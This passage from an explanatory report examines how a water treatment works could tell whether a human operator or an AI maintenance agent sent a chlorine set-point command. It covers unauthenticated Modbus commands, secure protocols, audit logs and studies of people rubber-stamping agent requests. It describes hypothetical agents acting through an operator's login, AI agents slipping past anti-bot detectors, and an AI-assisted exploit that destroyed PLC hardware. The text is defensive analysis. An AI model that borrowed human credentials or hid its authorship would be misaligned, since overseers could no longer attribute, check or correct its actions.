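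Attacks in 2026 also exposed a gap in the engineers' approach. From 27 July, water utilities in at least seven US states reported that attackers had reached their PLCs over the internet. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which cut staff off from the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. The FBI and EPA do not mention AI in these attacks, but an agent with the same access could make the same changes. A cap on chlorine would not have prevented any of these changes. The damage depended partly on whether a utility could run its equipment by hand, and the FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise doing so.

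A limit in a PLC also stops working if the PLC is destroyed. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout accidentally destroyed hardware while using Claude, with considerable guidance, to help adapt an attack from one controller model to another. At the works, engineers could wire the pump and valve to go to a safe state if the PLC stopped responding.

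### After the plant refuses a command

Suppose the PLC refuses a set-point of 18 at 02:14. Nobody gets an overdose, but the works still has to decide whether to cut off anyone's access. If the operator mistyped 1.8, nobody needs to lose access. If an intruder has the operator's password, the works should cancel the password at once. If the maintenance agent misread a ticket, staff should suspend the agent and warn its supplier.

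The warning is urgent because many copies of the same agent can be in use. One operator's typing mistake is little evidence that other operators will make it. But if a contractor runs an agent with the same model and instructions at 40 water works, a ticket that misled one copy may mislead the rest, and some of those works may have looser limits. If an alarm records only "value refused", investigators can't tell whether to suspect one operator or 40 installations, or whom to hold responsible.

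The sender's identity also helps staff interpret warning signs. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise plants to look for connection patterns that suggest automated scripts rather than human operators. Once a plant has its own agent, automated traffic is normal, and staff need to know which traffic comes from that agent.

Even the limits can depend on who issues the command. If contaminated water arrives, an operator may need to raise the chlorine to 3.0 mg/L, and US rules allow utilities to exceed the usual limit temporarily in such an emergency. A clamp at 2.0 would block that dose, while a clamp at 3.0 would let an agent use it when there is no emergency. The waterworks could give the operator a wider range than the agent, but the system would then have to tell them apart. An engineer might prefer a key switch at the panel that widens the range for an hour. This avoids relying on a login,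 but it is still a way of checking that a person is present.

Someone must also be able to change the maximum from 2.0 when the plant or the rules change. The author of that command matters a great deal, because whoever can change the limit can defeat it. The works could require two people to approve the change, even if it let an agent adjust the dose freely within the limit.

### Combining limits with identity

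Most advocates of limits do not ask plants to abandon identity checks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Engineering in Cyber Resilience with Cyber-Informed Engineering* (2024) presents the approach as extra protection against the most catastrophic consequences if ordinary cyber defences fail. CISA and its partners ask for both safe operating bounds and a distinct, logged identity for AI.

Speed is one reason to separate checking the sender from enforcing physical limits. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective relay on a power grid that runs on a 4-millisecond cycle. A check for faked recordings that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal cannot run within that cycle, though it could help verify an operator's spoken command beforehand. Similarly, the works could check the sender when a new set-point arrives and let the dosing loop enforce the physical limits.

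The views still conflict when money is short. A small water treatment works may have to choose between a second chlorine analyser and a system for signing commands. The analyser is the better first purchase where an overdose could reach the public, because it works even if an attacker has every password. Signing adds more where equipment already makes the worst outcomes impossible, because the remaining danger comes from permitted commands that somebody will later have to explain.

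## Whether field equipment can check a signature

A water works that uses signed commands also needs equipment that can check them. Agent keys, delegation tokens and presence checks all produce evidence that a computer must verify before it acts. At the water works, that computer has so far been the SCADA server, which sits above the gateway, the PLC and the pump. If only the server checks signatures, anyone who gets onto the network below it can change the chlorine dose with an unsigned command.

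### The twelve bytes that set the dose

Many PLCs accept commands in Modbus, which its specification, *Modbus Application Protocol V1 1b*, describes as a de facto standard since 1979. The version for ordinary computer networks, Modbus/TCP, puts a seven-byte header in front of each command, and Chipkin's *modbus tcp mbap header and message format reference* lists the header's fields. Suppose the PLC keeps the chlorine set-point in register 40, in hundredths of a milligram per litre. The complete command to set 1.8 mg/L is then twelve bytes long:

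| Bytes | Value (hexadecimal) | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 02 17 | Transaction identifier | A number for matching the reply to the request |
| 3–4 | 00 00 | Protocol identifier | Always zero for Modbus |
| 5–6 | 00 06 | Length | Six more bytes follow |
| 7 | 01 | Unit identifier | The device that should receive the command |
| 8 | 06 | Function code | Write one register |
| 9–10 | 00 28 | Register address | Register 40 |
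| 11–12 | 00 B4 | Value | 180, meaning 1.80 mg/L |

None of these fields identifies the sender. The sending computer chooses the transaction identifier, and the unit identifier refers to the receiver. GE's *TCP Communication* explains that the unit identifier lets a gateway with one network address serve several devices behind it. The command also has no password or authentication code for the PLC to check. If the PLC accepts the command, it replies with the same twelve bytes.

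The network packet around the command includes a sender's address, but at the works this is the gateway's address no matter who asked for 1.8, and an intruder on the same network can often take it over. On an older serial cable, the message has no sender's address and is only eight bytes long, including a checksum that detects line noise but that anybody can calculate. IETF's *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, describes the security of purely serial links as an unresolved challenge.

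Dale Peterson, a specialist in control-system security, points out that attackers don't need to hack such a controller, because it will obey "legitimate, documented commands" from anyone who can reach it. Most industrial networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide that CISA wrote with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State.

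### What the secure versions add

Secure alternatives to the common industrial protocols exist, but few put a digital signature on every command. More often, the two ends use signatures or certificates to set up a connection, then protect each message with a message authentication code (MAC). The equipment can check a MAC quickly, but a MAC is weaker evidence than a signature for an outside investigator.

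**Modbus/TCP Security** sends the same twelve bytes over mutual TLS, to port 802 on the PLC instead of 502, according to the Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security*. A certificate can also include a role, and the PLC can check whether that role may write to register 40. In an example from *Evolving towards secure Modbus*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), a device holds the role "Operator". A PLC's log could therefore attribute a command to "Operator" when no human operator had seen it.

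The role is a piece of text, so the works could create a role called "AI agent". The SCADA server would need two certificates, one for commands from people and one for commands from agents, with a separate connection for each. A suitable PLC could then accept a narrower range of doses on the agent's connection. The PLC would still depend on the server to sort the commands correctly.

**DNP3 Secure Authentication** protects a protocol that many North American electricity and water utilities use. Ordinary DNP3 messages include the addresses of both devices, but the receiver has no way to verify them. In version 5 of the secure extension, a change to the chlorine dose would go like this:

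1. The SCADA server sends the new set-point to the field device.
2. The device recognises the command as critical, holds it and replies with a random challenge.
3. The server calculates a MAC over the challenge and the command, using a temporary key, and returns it with a user number.
4. The device makes the same calculation and carries out the command if the results match.

A faster mode puts the MAC in the original command and skips the challenge. The works could give each operator a different user number with its own role, but a correct MAC would not prove that the operator sent the command, because the keys are on the server. If the agent has logged in to the server as operator 17, the server will calculate a correct MAC for user 17. A utility can also run the whole server under one default user.

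IEC 62351 is a family of security standards for power systems. One part uses TLS to protect connections, another applies a challenge method like DNP3's to related protocols, and part 8 covers role-based access control. A person or program presents a token, such as a certificate with an extra field, that specifies a role and may limit it to one area of the grid. The standard roles include viewer, operator, engineer and installer. Part 8 uses "subjects" to mean human users, automated systems and software applications, and any of them can hold the operator role. Roles make permissions easier to manage, but they don't show which kind of subject is using them.

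**OPC UA**, a newer protocol for exchanging industrial data, comes closest to what the works needs because it can identify the program and the user separately. The client program presents its own certificate when it connects, then logs in a user with a password, a certificate or a token from a login server, or anonymously if the receiving server allows it. The works can also restrict a role to certain programs. If only the HMI could use the operator role, an agent that had copied the operator's password could not get the role through its own software, which lacks the HMI's certificate, but an agent that worked the HMI's screen still could.

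| Protocol | What the receiver checks | Whom this identifies | Standard field for "human or AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus/TCP | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Modbus/TCP Security | Certificate on connection, then a MAC on each message | A device or program, perhaps with a role | None |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication, version 5 | MAC on each critical command | The server, and the user it claims to act for | None |
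| IEC 62351, part 8 | Token with a role | A named person or program, and its role | None |
| OPC UA | Program's certificate and user's login | A program and a user account | None |

A plant can make up for the missing field with naming rules, such as requiring that an agent's account name begin with "agent-". Those rules are only as reliable as the plant's control over who uses each account.

### Where the agent's signature stops

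Once the SCADA server has verified and stored the maintenance agent's signed request for 1.8 mg/L, the works has good evidence of which agent asked for what.

The server then forwards the command over OPC UA under its own certificate, which the gateway verifies correctly. When the gateway writes the twelve bytes to the PLC, the server's identity is lost as well. Although every check succeeded, the PLC has no evidence of who sent or forwarded the command.

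The gateway can't solve this by passing the agent's signature along, because the signature covers a web request addressed to the SCADA server and the Modbus command has no room for it. Even if the PLC received the original request by another route, it would need a mapping from "chlorine 1.8" to the value 180 in register 40. A delegation token has the same problem. An HDP token can be verified offline, which would suit an isolated plant, but only by equipment that can receive it.

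Remote access creates a similar break. A jump host is a hardened computer that remote users must log in to before they can reach anything else in the plant. CISA strongly recommends using one to add user authentication to older networks, requiring more than a password to log in and ideally recording each session. The jump host can identify the engineer who logged in, but the PLC beyond it receives commands from the jump host or from another computer behind it. Suppliers of dosing equipment also put their checks upstream of the field equipment. Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) reports that ProMinent's cloud platform now lets users change set-points off-site, with two-factor authentication, role-based permissions and an audit trail.

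### A log that joins the pieces

If the evidence can't travel with the command, the works can keep it at each step and record how the steps connect. For the 02:14 change, it would need four records:

- The SCADA server keeps the agent's signed request and gives it a command number, say 88213, which it sends on to the gateway.
- The gateway records 88213, the server's certificate, the twelve bytes it sent, the time and the PLC's reply.
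- A network tap between the gateway and the PLC makes its own copy of the twelve bytes as they pass.
- The SCADA server records the value of register 40 when it next polls the PLC.

OPC UA has a field for the command number. Each request can include an audit entry identifier, which refers to an entry in the client's log. The receiving server can copy this identifier into its audit record, along with the user and the old and new values. The works would have to configure both ends to use it. Modbus has only a two-byte transaction identifier, with 65,536 possible values. A gateway that sent one command a second would start repeating numbers after about 18 hours, so an investigator would need the time as well as the number.

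The tap matters because the gateway's log covers only what the gateway did, and an intruder who controls the gateway can falsify it. If the tap's copy contains a write to register 40 that the gateway never logged, either the gateway's log is wrong or the command came from somewhere else, such as a laptop plugged into the control network. If register 40 changes but the tap recorded no write, investigators should check whether somebody used the PLC's own panel or a separate connection.

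CISA recommends taps because they observe traffic without adding load or requiring changes to the network's switches. It also advises plants to store recordings of privileged sessions outside the OT network, over a link that can't be used to control anything inside it. The same arrangement would protect these four records. Logging on OT equipment is often minimal, so many plants would have little to build on.

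Investigators can use this log in the morning to see that the maintenance agent requested the dose, but the log cannot stop an intruder from writing directly to the PLC at 02:14.

### Why operators leave authentication off

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes CISA as saying that secure industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades. The secure version of Modbus is newer, and the Modbus Organization first demonstrated it between different companies' products in 2017. In February 2026, CISA published a study of what hinders the use of secure protocols, *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, based on interviews with owners and operators in five sectors, including water and energy.

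Cost was a primary barrier to adoption, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Operators said upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the component itself. Some vendors then charged a licence fee to turn the feature on. Operators wanted message signing because it would stop an attacker from forging commands, but they found network segmentation and monitoring easier to budget for.

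Segmentation divides a plant's network into zones and restricts traffic between them. GovWin's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA doubts whether segmentation is enough on its own, since Chinese state-sponsored attackers have repeatedly reached supposedly segmented field networks. Segmentation is an even poorer substitute for signatures when the question is whether a person or an agent sent a command. The operator and the maintenance agent are both allowed inside the zone, so knowing that a command came from there doesn't show which of them sent it.

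Old equipment also stays in service for a long time. *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre, predicts that the industry will be working around insecure protocols for decades. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure told Industrial News that some operators can't retrofit their equipment because the hardware is too weak, the vendor won't support the change, or the change would fall outside the safety certification.

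Certificates need ongoing upkeep. Most of the operators CISA interviewed found them difficult to deploy and maintain, and needed outside help. According to Help Net Security, operations staff look after the field devices and security staff look after the certificates, but neither group is fully responsible for renewing them. Operators feared that an expired certificate would cause equipment to drop a critical safety message.

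That fear is reasonable. SPIRE can give the agent a new certificate every hour because the agent's server is always connected to the system that issues them. A PLC on an isolated network may have to keep one for years. The PLC also needs a correct clock to judge whether a certificate has expired, and if it loses its clock setting in a power cut, it could reject every valid certificate. If a PLC fails at 3 a.m., the technician who fits the spare would need a certificate for it before the gateway could connect.

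CISA says in its zero trust guide that signatures are generally safer than encryption when certificates expire, because operations can continue if the messages are still readable. But they can continue only if the PLC obeys commands whose signatures have failed the check, and a PLC configured that way will also obey an intruder. The plant's operator has to decide, for each kind of command, whether refusing a genuine command or accepting a false one would do more harm.

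Many operators also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would stop their monitoring tools from reading the traffic. CISA responds that a plant can sign messages without encrypting them.

### How much delay a signature adds

Operators concerned about delay most often have in mind the 3-millisecond end-to-end limit that IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, sets for certain protection messages. They worried that devices with slow processors could not sign messages within that time, and the history of IEC 62351, a related security standard, supports them. An early version called for a digital signature on each of these messages, which proved too slow for ordinary substation equipment. The 2020 edition uses message authentication codes (MACs).

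A chlorine set-point has no such deadline. The dose may take hours to reach its new value, so the works could spend a full second checking the command. Slow links are a bigger concern. A serial line that runs at 9,600 bits per second and uses 11 bits for each byte would need these times:

| What the line carries | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus command to set the dose | 8 bytes | 9 milliseconds |
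| MAC, as DNP3 may use on a network | 16 bytes | 18 milliseconds |
| Compact digital signature of a current type | 64 bytes | 73 milliseconds |
| Smallest signature in ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers | 2,420 bytes | 2.8 seconds |

These figures exclude the calculation, which depends on the processor. A 64-byte signature works for an occasional change of dose, but it would slow a line on which the server polls dozens of devices. The quantum-resistant signature is far too long for a single serial Modbus message, which can hold at most 256 bytes. GovWin notes that equipment now on sale will probably still be in use when the change to quantum-resistant methods comes. MACs grow much less with that change, so they may remain the practical choice close to the machine even though they are weaker evidence. CISA wants manufacturers to publish performance data for their secure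 products, which would let a plant replace estimates like these with measurements.

CISA's interviews can explain why operators hold back from using the secure protocols, but they don't measure how many do. Published counts of plants that use these protocols are hard to find. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, says only that adoption of secure Modbus remains limited because of older devices. CISA says plants often disable the secure features they already have, to simplify integration or keep older devices working.

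Many water utilities have more basic problems than whether their equipment can check a signature. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that recent attacks reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, and much of it had default passwords or none. Those utilities would gain more from disconnecting the equipment than from any signature scheme.

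### How far down a check can reach

A works can already enforce the agent's own signature at the SCADA server, which can also check a delegation token or an operator's approval of the exact dose. With custom software, the works could move the signature check to the gateway. The server would forward the agent's original signed request, and the gateway would verify the signature, confirm that the 1.8 in the request matched the value it was about to write, and only then send the twelve bytes. An intruder who took over the SCADA server could then no longer forge a command from the agent.

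A new PLC that supports OPC UA or secure Modbus can refuse a connection from an unknown program or a role without permission. However, it would normally check the gateway or server, not the agent behind them. An old Modbus PLC cannot check signatures. The pump receives only an electrical signal for its speed, so the last place to stop a forged command is the PLC or something directly in front of it.

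Peterson wants plants to plan to replace insecure protocols and controllers. The cheaper retrofit, which CISA calls wrapping, keeps the old equipment and adds authentication at a gateway. Wrapping doesn't protect the connection between the gateway and the PLC, so the gateway should sit as close to the PLC as possible. A short cable inside the PLC's locked cabinet leaves very little exposed, whereas a gateway in an office down the corridor leaves a long run of cable and perhaps several network switches, where anyone with access can write to register 40. The works would also have to close the PLC's other network connections, including any modem that a vendor uses for support.

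Installing the gateway changes safety-related equipment. CISA expects such changes to go through engineering and safety reviews, with a full backup before and after, and the work may need a planned outage. Staff would first have to identify every device that legitimately sends commands to the PLC, because the gateway would block any they missed, such as a maintenance laptop.

According to GovWin, CISA's study recommends starting with signatures but no encryption, and still accepting messages that fail the signature check. The works could then find devices with wrong clocks or missing certificates while the plant kept running. A forged command would still change the dose at this stage, so the alarm for a failed signature has to reach someone who can act on it. As confidence grows, the works can begin to refuse unsigned messages. CISA would first secure remote access, links between network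 zones, and changes to firmware or control logic.

By that order, a contractor's new PLC program would need a valid signature well before a routine change from 1.2 to 1.8 did. A small works with one old PLC might sensibly put a gateway in the cabinet now, keep a manual control that works without the gateway, and require authentication in the new PLC when the old one wears out.

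## Whether any record can show that a person decided

Suppose the water works' SCADA server refuses any set-point change without a valid signature. An investigator later finds two changes to 1.8 mg/L in the log, one signed with the maintenance agent's key and the other with the operator's. The agent's signature is good evidence that the agent sent the command. The operator's signature is good evidence that someone or something used the operator's key, but it doesn't show that the operator decided on 1.8 mg/L.

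### A claim about software and a claim about a mind

"An agent sent this" is a claim about software, and the works can test it against other records. If the harness's log shows a model output containing a command for 1.8 just before the signature, the claim is well supported. If there is no such output, a script or an employee may have used the agent's key.

No log records whether a person decided on a command, because the decision happens in that person's head. A presence check such as WebAuthn gives good evidence that the operator was there, but the operator may have been passing on a number that the agent suggested. Without a presence check, the investigator can't even rule out that software acted inside the operator's session.

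Otsuka and colleagues point out that a person has a body, with fingerprints and a face that stay much the same for years. An agent has nothing comparable, so the works can establish which operator was at the desk more firmly than which version of an agent was running. But it can't tell from the operator's presence whether the operator used their own judgement.

In a log's "human or AI" field, solid evidence can support an entry that an agent sent the command, but not an entry that no AI was involved. The operator may have typed in a number that an AI suggested on another screen a minute earlier.

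### From typing unaided to standing permission

An operator may work out a dose alone or be asleep while the agent chooses one, and there are many degrees of involvement in between. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the decisions of nuclear control-room operators into levels of automation, according to the information processing involved. A rougher scale will do for the chlorine command:

| Involvement | At the water works | What a careful record shows | What it leaves open |
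|---|---|---|---|
| Typed unaided | The operator sees a low reading, works out 1.8 and types it | The operator's login, the HMI and the time | Whether anything suggested the value |
| Accepted a recommendation | The agent proposes 1.8, and the operator types it or clicks "approve" | For a click, the proposal and the approval; for typing, only the operator's entry | Whether the operator checked the proposal |
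| Approved a batch | At 22:00 the agent lists 14 changes for the night, and the operator approves them all with one touch | One signature over the whole list | Whether the operator noticed the 1.8 |
| Standing permission | At 18:00 the operator lets the agent choose any dose from 1.0 to 2.0 until morning | The grant, and the agent's signature on the change | Nothing about who chose 1.8: the agent did |

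An operator who types in the agent's recommendation by hand leaves the same entry as one who worked out the dose alone. This is probably common, since most of the AI in today's plants advises a person, who then enters the number. A shift manager might also read the agent's advice and phone it to the control room, in which case even the operator may not know that the number came from software.

An "unaided" decision may also involve software, since operators have long relied on trend charts, alarms and dosing tables, many of which software produces. For attesting commands, the useful distinction is whether the person or the software proposed the value. An operator who gets a suggestion of 1.8 and enters 1.6 falls somewhere between the top two rows, and that change is better evidence of thinking than a record from either row.

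### How often people approve what an agent asks

The best data on how often people approve AI agents' requests comes from programmers, because coding agents may ask them for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

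The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

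The company was announcing that this classifier would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with much less at stake than when an operator doses a town's water. Some of the decline may reflect which testers remained, since those who reached the fiftieth prompt may have clicked quickly from the start. Even so, the experiment tested human approvers, which the work on approval gateways did not. A quiet night of 40 harmless requests followed by a bad one is close to the pattern on which the testers did worst.

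People seem to engage more with plans than with individual commands. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of requests to run individual commands. Some of those users may simply want the work done differently, rather than having looked for danger. Still, an operator might well think harder about an agent's plan for managing the chlorine tonight than about its fourteenth small adjustment. But approving a plan comes close to giving standing permission. The operator may think more about the night as a whole, but the record is then weaker evidence that they decided on 1.8 specifically.

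Users also delegate more to agents as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, summarising an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, particularly when something looked unusual. For an investigator, an interruption is better evidence than an approval that a person decided, because somebody who stops an agent has usually noticed something.

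Many of these users already give the agent standing permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Since 14 August, new sessions on several plans have used the classifier by default, so no person approves most of the agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

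An operator gets fewer requests than a programmer and knows the process well, so these rates may not apply in a control room. Research on how operators and other specialists respond to bad advice is a better guide.

### Following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

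*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in a setting fairly close to a water works. Twenty-four people ran a process-control simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might. Seeing the misses made people less complacent about the alarms and reduced their errors of omission, but had no effect on how far they trusted the diagnoses or on errors of commission. By analogy, an operator who has learned that the chlorine alarm can fail may still accept the agent's explanation when the alarm goes off. The study was small, and its aid was much simpler than a language model, which can also generate fluent arguments for its advice.

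Specialists can be badly misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly changed like this:

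| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers simulated the AI, so the figures measure trust in apparent AI advice, not the performance of a real product.

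Putting the readings next to the advice may not be enough. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a patient-monitoring experiment in which accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions degraded proper decision-making by more than 100%, even when the accompanying data did not support them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A plant that lets operators approve a command with one click but requires a form to refuse it encourages them to approve.

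However, serious evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker when specialists do realistic work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Three others gave specialists realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four negative studies also gave specialists tasks suited to their work. Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy switched to an AI system's wrong answer at less than half the general public's rate.

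An operator who has run the same plant for ten years probably resembles those specialists more than the online workers. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an earlier review, found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when several tasks competed for their attention, and reported that simple practice did not overcome it. One person on a night shift, with an alarm sounding and a pump to restart, has competing tasks of this kind. The studies show that an investigator can't infer from an approval that the operator checked the command, even if the operator was trained, though they don't show that operators usually approve without thinking.

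Adding a second approver may help less than it seems to. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so a two-person rule protects better against a rogue operator than against a shared mistake. As agents improve, approvals may also become weaker evidence that a person decided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases the bias because people get out of the habit of looking for errors.

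### Recognising an agent by how it uses the screen

Typing and pointer movements might show whether a person or software was working at the HMI, even if a signature can't. This approach has some promise because the two classifiers identified web agents very well on test sites. Later studies have tried it on more agents and with ordinary bot detectors.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to classify visitors as humans or bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of those sessions as human, while the fourth classified them all as bots. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers correctly identified every agent in the test data in all 30 runs.

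That perfect score comes from one agent using one browser-automation tool. Choudhary and colleagues found that the signal came from the tool, not the model's reasoning, so an ordinary script using the same tool would probably leave similar traces. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) shows this problem on office computers with a "behavioural twin", a script that behaved exactly like an agent except for the remote service it contacted. Rules based only on behaviour either flagged both or missed both. A detector that also recognised the address of a language-model service told them apart. For the works, an unexpected connection from the operator's workstation to a model provider may therefore be a better clue than typing rhythm.

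Commercial anti-bot products also gave mixed results. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026), nine agent set-ups each completed an online survey 40 times. Cloudflare flagged none of the 360 runs. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged every run by two of the set-ups and no run by three others. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) tested six agents and found that some got past every product it tested, although a combination of network and browser details distinguished all six from people.

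In the survey experiment, written answers distinguished agents from people best, and timing did so poorly. A set-point change contains no written answer to analyse, only a value such as "1.8". It also takes only seconds, whereas Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes.

When agents are rare, even a detector with a small error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by 12 people, six bots and three agents, and their classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy. Suppose a detector at the works was wrong 4% of the time, and an agent had secretly made 10 of the last 1,000 changes at the HMI. The detector would flag nearly all of those 10, along with about 40 changes that operators had made themselves, so about four in five alarms would be false.

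The results also date quickly. ChatGPT Agent's browser details changed while Wang and colleagues were still collecting data. Kang and colleagues singled out another agent, Skyvern, for its human-like mix of typing and mouse movement, but Wang and colleagues saw its pointer jump straight to each click. Rilla and colleagues ran their agents in January and February 2026, partly on GPT-4o. Outside testers were evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 by July, before the study was published at the end of September. A plant that relied on such a detector would have to retest it every time an agent or its software changed.

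Even a perfect detector of human behaviour could show only who operated the controls, not who made the decision. When an operator enters the agent's recommended value of 1.8, the mouse movements look human because a person is making them, but they don't show that the value came from the agent.

### A fuller record of an approval

Most approval logs could contain much more than they do. In a simulated formaldehyde plant from *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants who agree with the AI's suggestion acknowledge it and then follow its instructions. A log of that click would show agreement and nothing about the reasons for it. Papantoniou and Hilton (2026), in *ANASSA*, a design for agents that work with maps, set a higher standard: the records should let somebody reconstruct every released decision, including the human part. For the chlorine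 change, such a record might read:

```
02:14:07  agent proposes a change from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L
02:15:02  operator opens the request; server shows the site, the
          current dose and six hours of chlorine readings
02:15:40  operator enters own estimate: 1.5
02:15:41  server shows the agent's value and reason
02:16:05  operator opens the second analyser's readings (40 seconds)
02:17:10  operator changes 1.8 to 1.6 and approves
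          requests already approved this shift: 31
```

An investigator should give these lines different weight. The time on screen works best as evidence against an approver, because nobody can read six hours of data in two seconds, but an operator who takes two minutes may have spent them doing something else.

A record that the operator opened the second analyser's readings is somewhat better evidence. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people who check more, for example by looking up a drug reference, follow wrong advice less often. But the paper also describes "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open the information that should have warned them and still make the error. The record can show that the readings were on the screen, and perhaps for how long, but not that the operator took them in.

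The change from 1.8 to 1.6 is the most persuasive line in the record, because the operator must have considered the number to alter it. Approving 1.8 unchanged would prove little either way, since the agent may have been right. The works should also be careful about praising edits, because if managers treat them as a sign of diligence, some operators will start taking a tenth off every dose.

Asking the operator for an estimate first makes an unchanged approval more informative. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment with 150 people, designed to test whether they judge defendants' guilt more accurately if they commit to a judgement before seeing an AI system's wrong assessment. If an operator enters 1.8 before seeing the agent's 1.8, the works has two largely separate judgements that agree, although both may rest on the same faulty sensor. The extra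 step takes time, so the works would probably keep it for large changes that are not urgent.

The works could also measure how reliable its operators' approvals are in general by occasionally inserting a request for an absurd dose, which the server would never carry out, and counting how many the operators refuse. If they caught nine in ten, their other approvals would deserve some weight, but if they caught only one in seven, as the coding testers did, an approval would be poor evidence that anyone had looked at the request. These tests use up operators' attention, so the works shouldn't run them during a real emergency.

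### Answering for an approval without proof of thought

Some people would say that this effort is unnecessary. A manager who signs a purchase order without reading it is usually still answerable for the purchase, and nobody has to prove what the manager was thinking. By the same reasoning, the works needs to show only that the operator had the authority to approve 1.8, could see the exact command and was free to refuse. Good records can establish most of that.

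Responsibility may also improve the approvals. *Check the box!* cites flight-simulation research in which people responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. An operator who knows they will be held responsible for the dose they approve has a reason to look at the second analyser's readings.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives reason to doubt that a record can show that a person decided. It questions the claim that AI systems advise health workers "who then make decisions", and describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient's chest pain. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, is more likely under a heavy workload and time pressure, and nobody can reliably remove it. The article therefore argues for compensating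 injured patients without requiring proof of fault.

A lone operator who has 40 requests to approve in a night is in a similar position, and the works set that number. Otsuka and colleagues argue that asking a person for consent through a separate device can't keep up with the pace of autonomous agents. It seems fair to hold operators responsible for their approvals when they have few enough requests to consider each one properly. Beyond that point, much of the responsibility belongs with whoever designed the process.

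Even after responsibility is settled, the investigator also has to find out who made any error. If 1.8 was a mistake, the works needs to know whether the operator or the agent misread the laboratory result, because an agent that misread it may be making the same error at every other works that runs a copy. The log entry "Proposed by the maintenance agent, approved by operator 17" preserves that distinction, which "human decision" would erase.

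## Who answers when people and agents share a login

The water works can hold operator 17 responsible for a dose only if its log distinguishes the operator's commands from the maintenance agent's. If both use the operator's login, either could have sent the 1.8 mg/L command. The operator can then blame the agent, and the works or the agent's supplier can blame the operator.

### How an agent gets somebody's login

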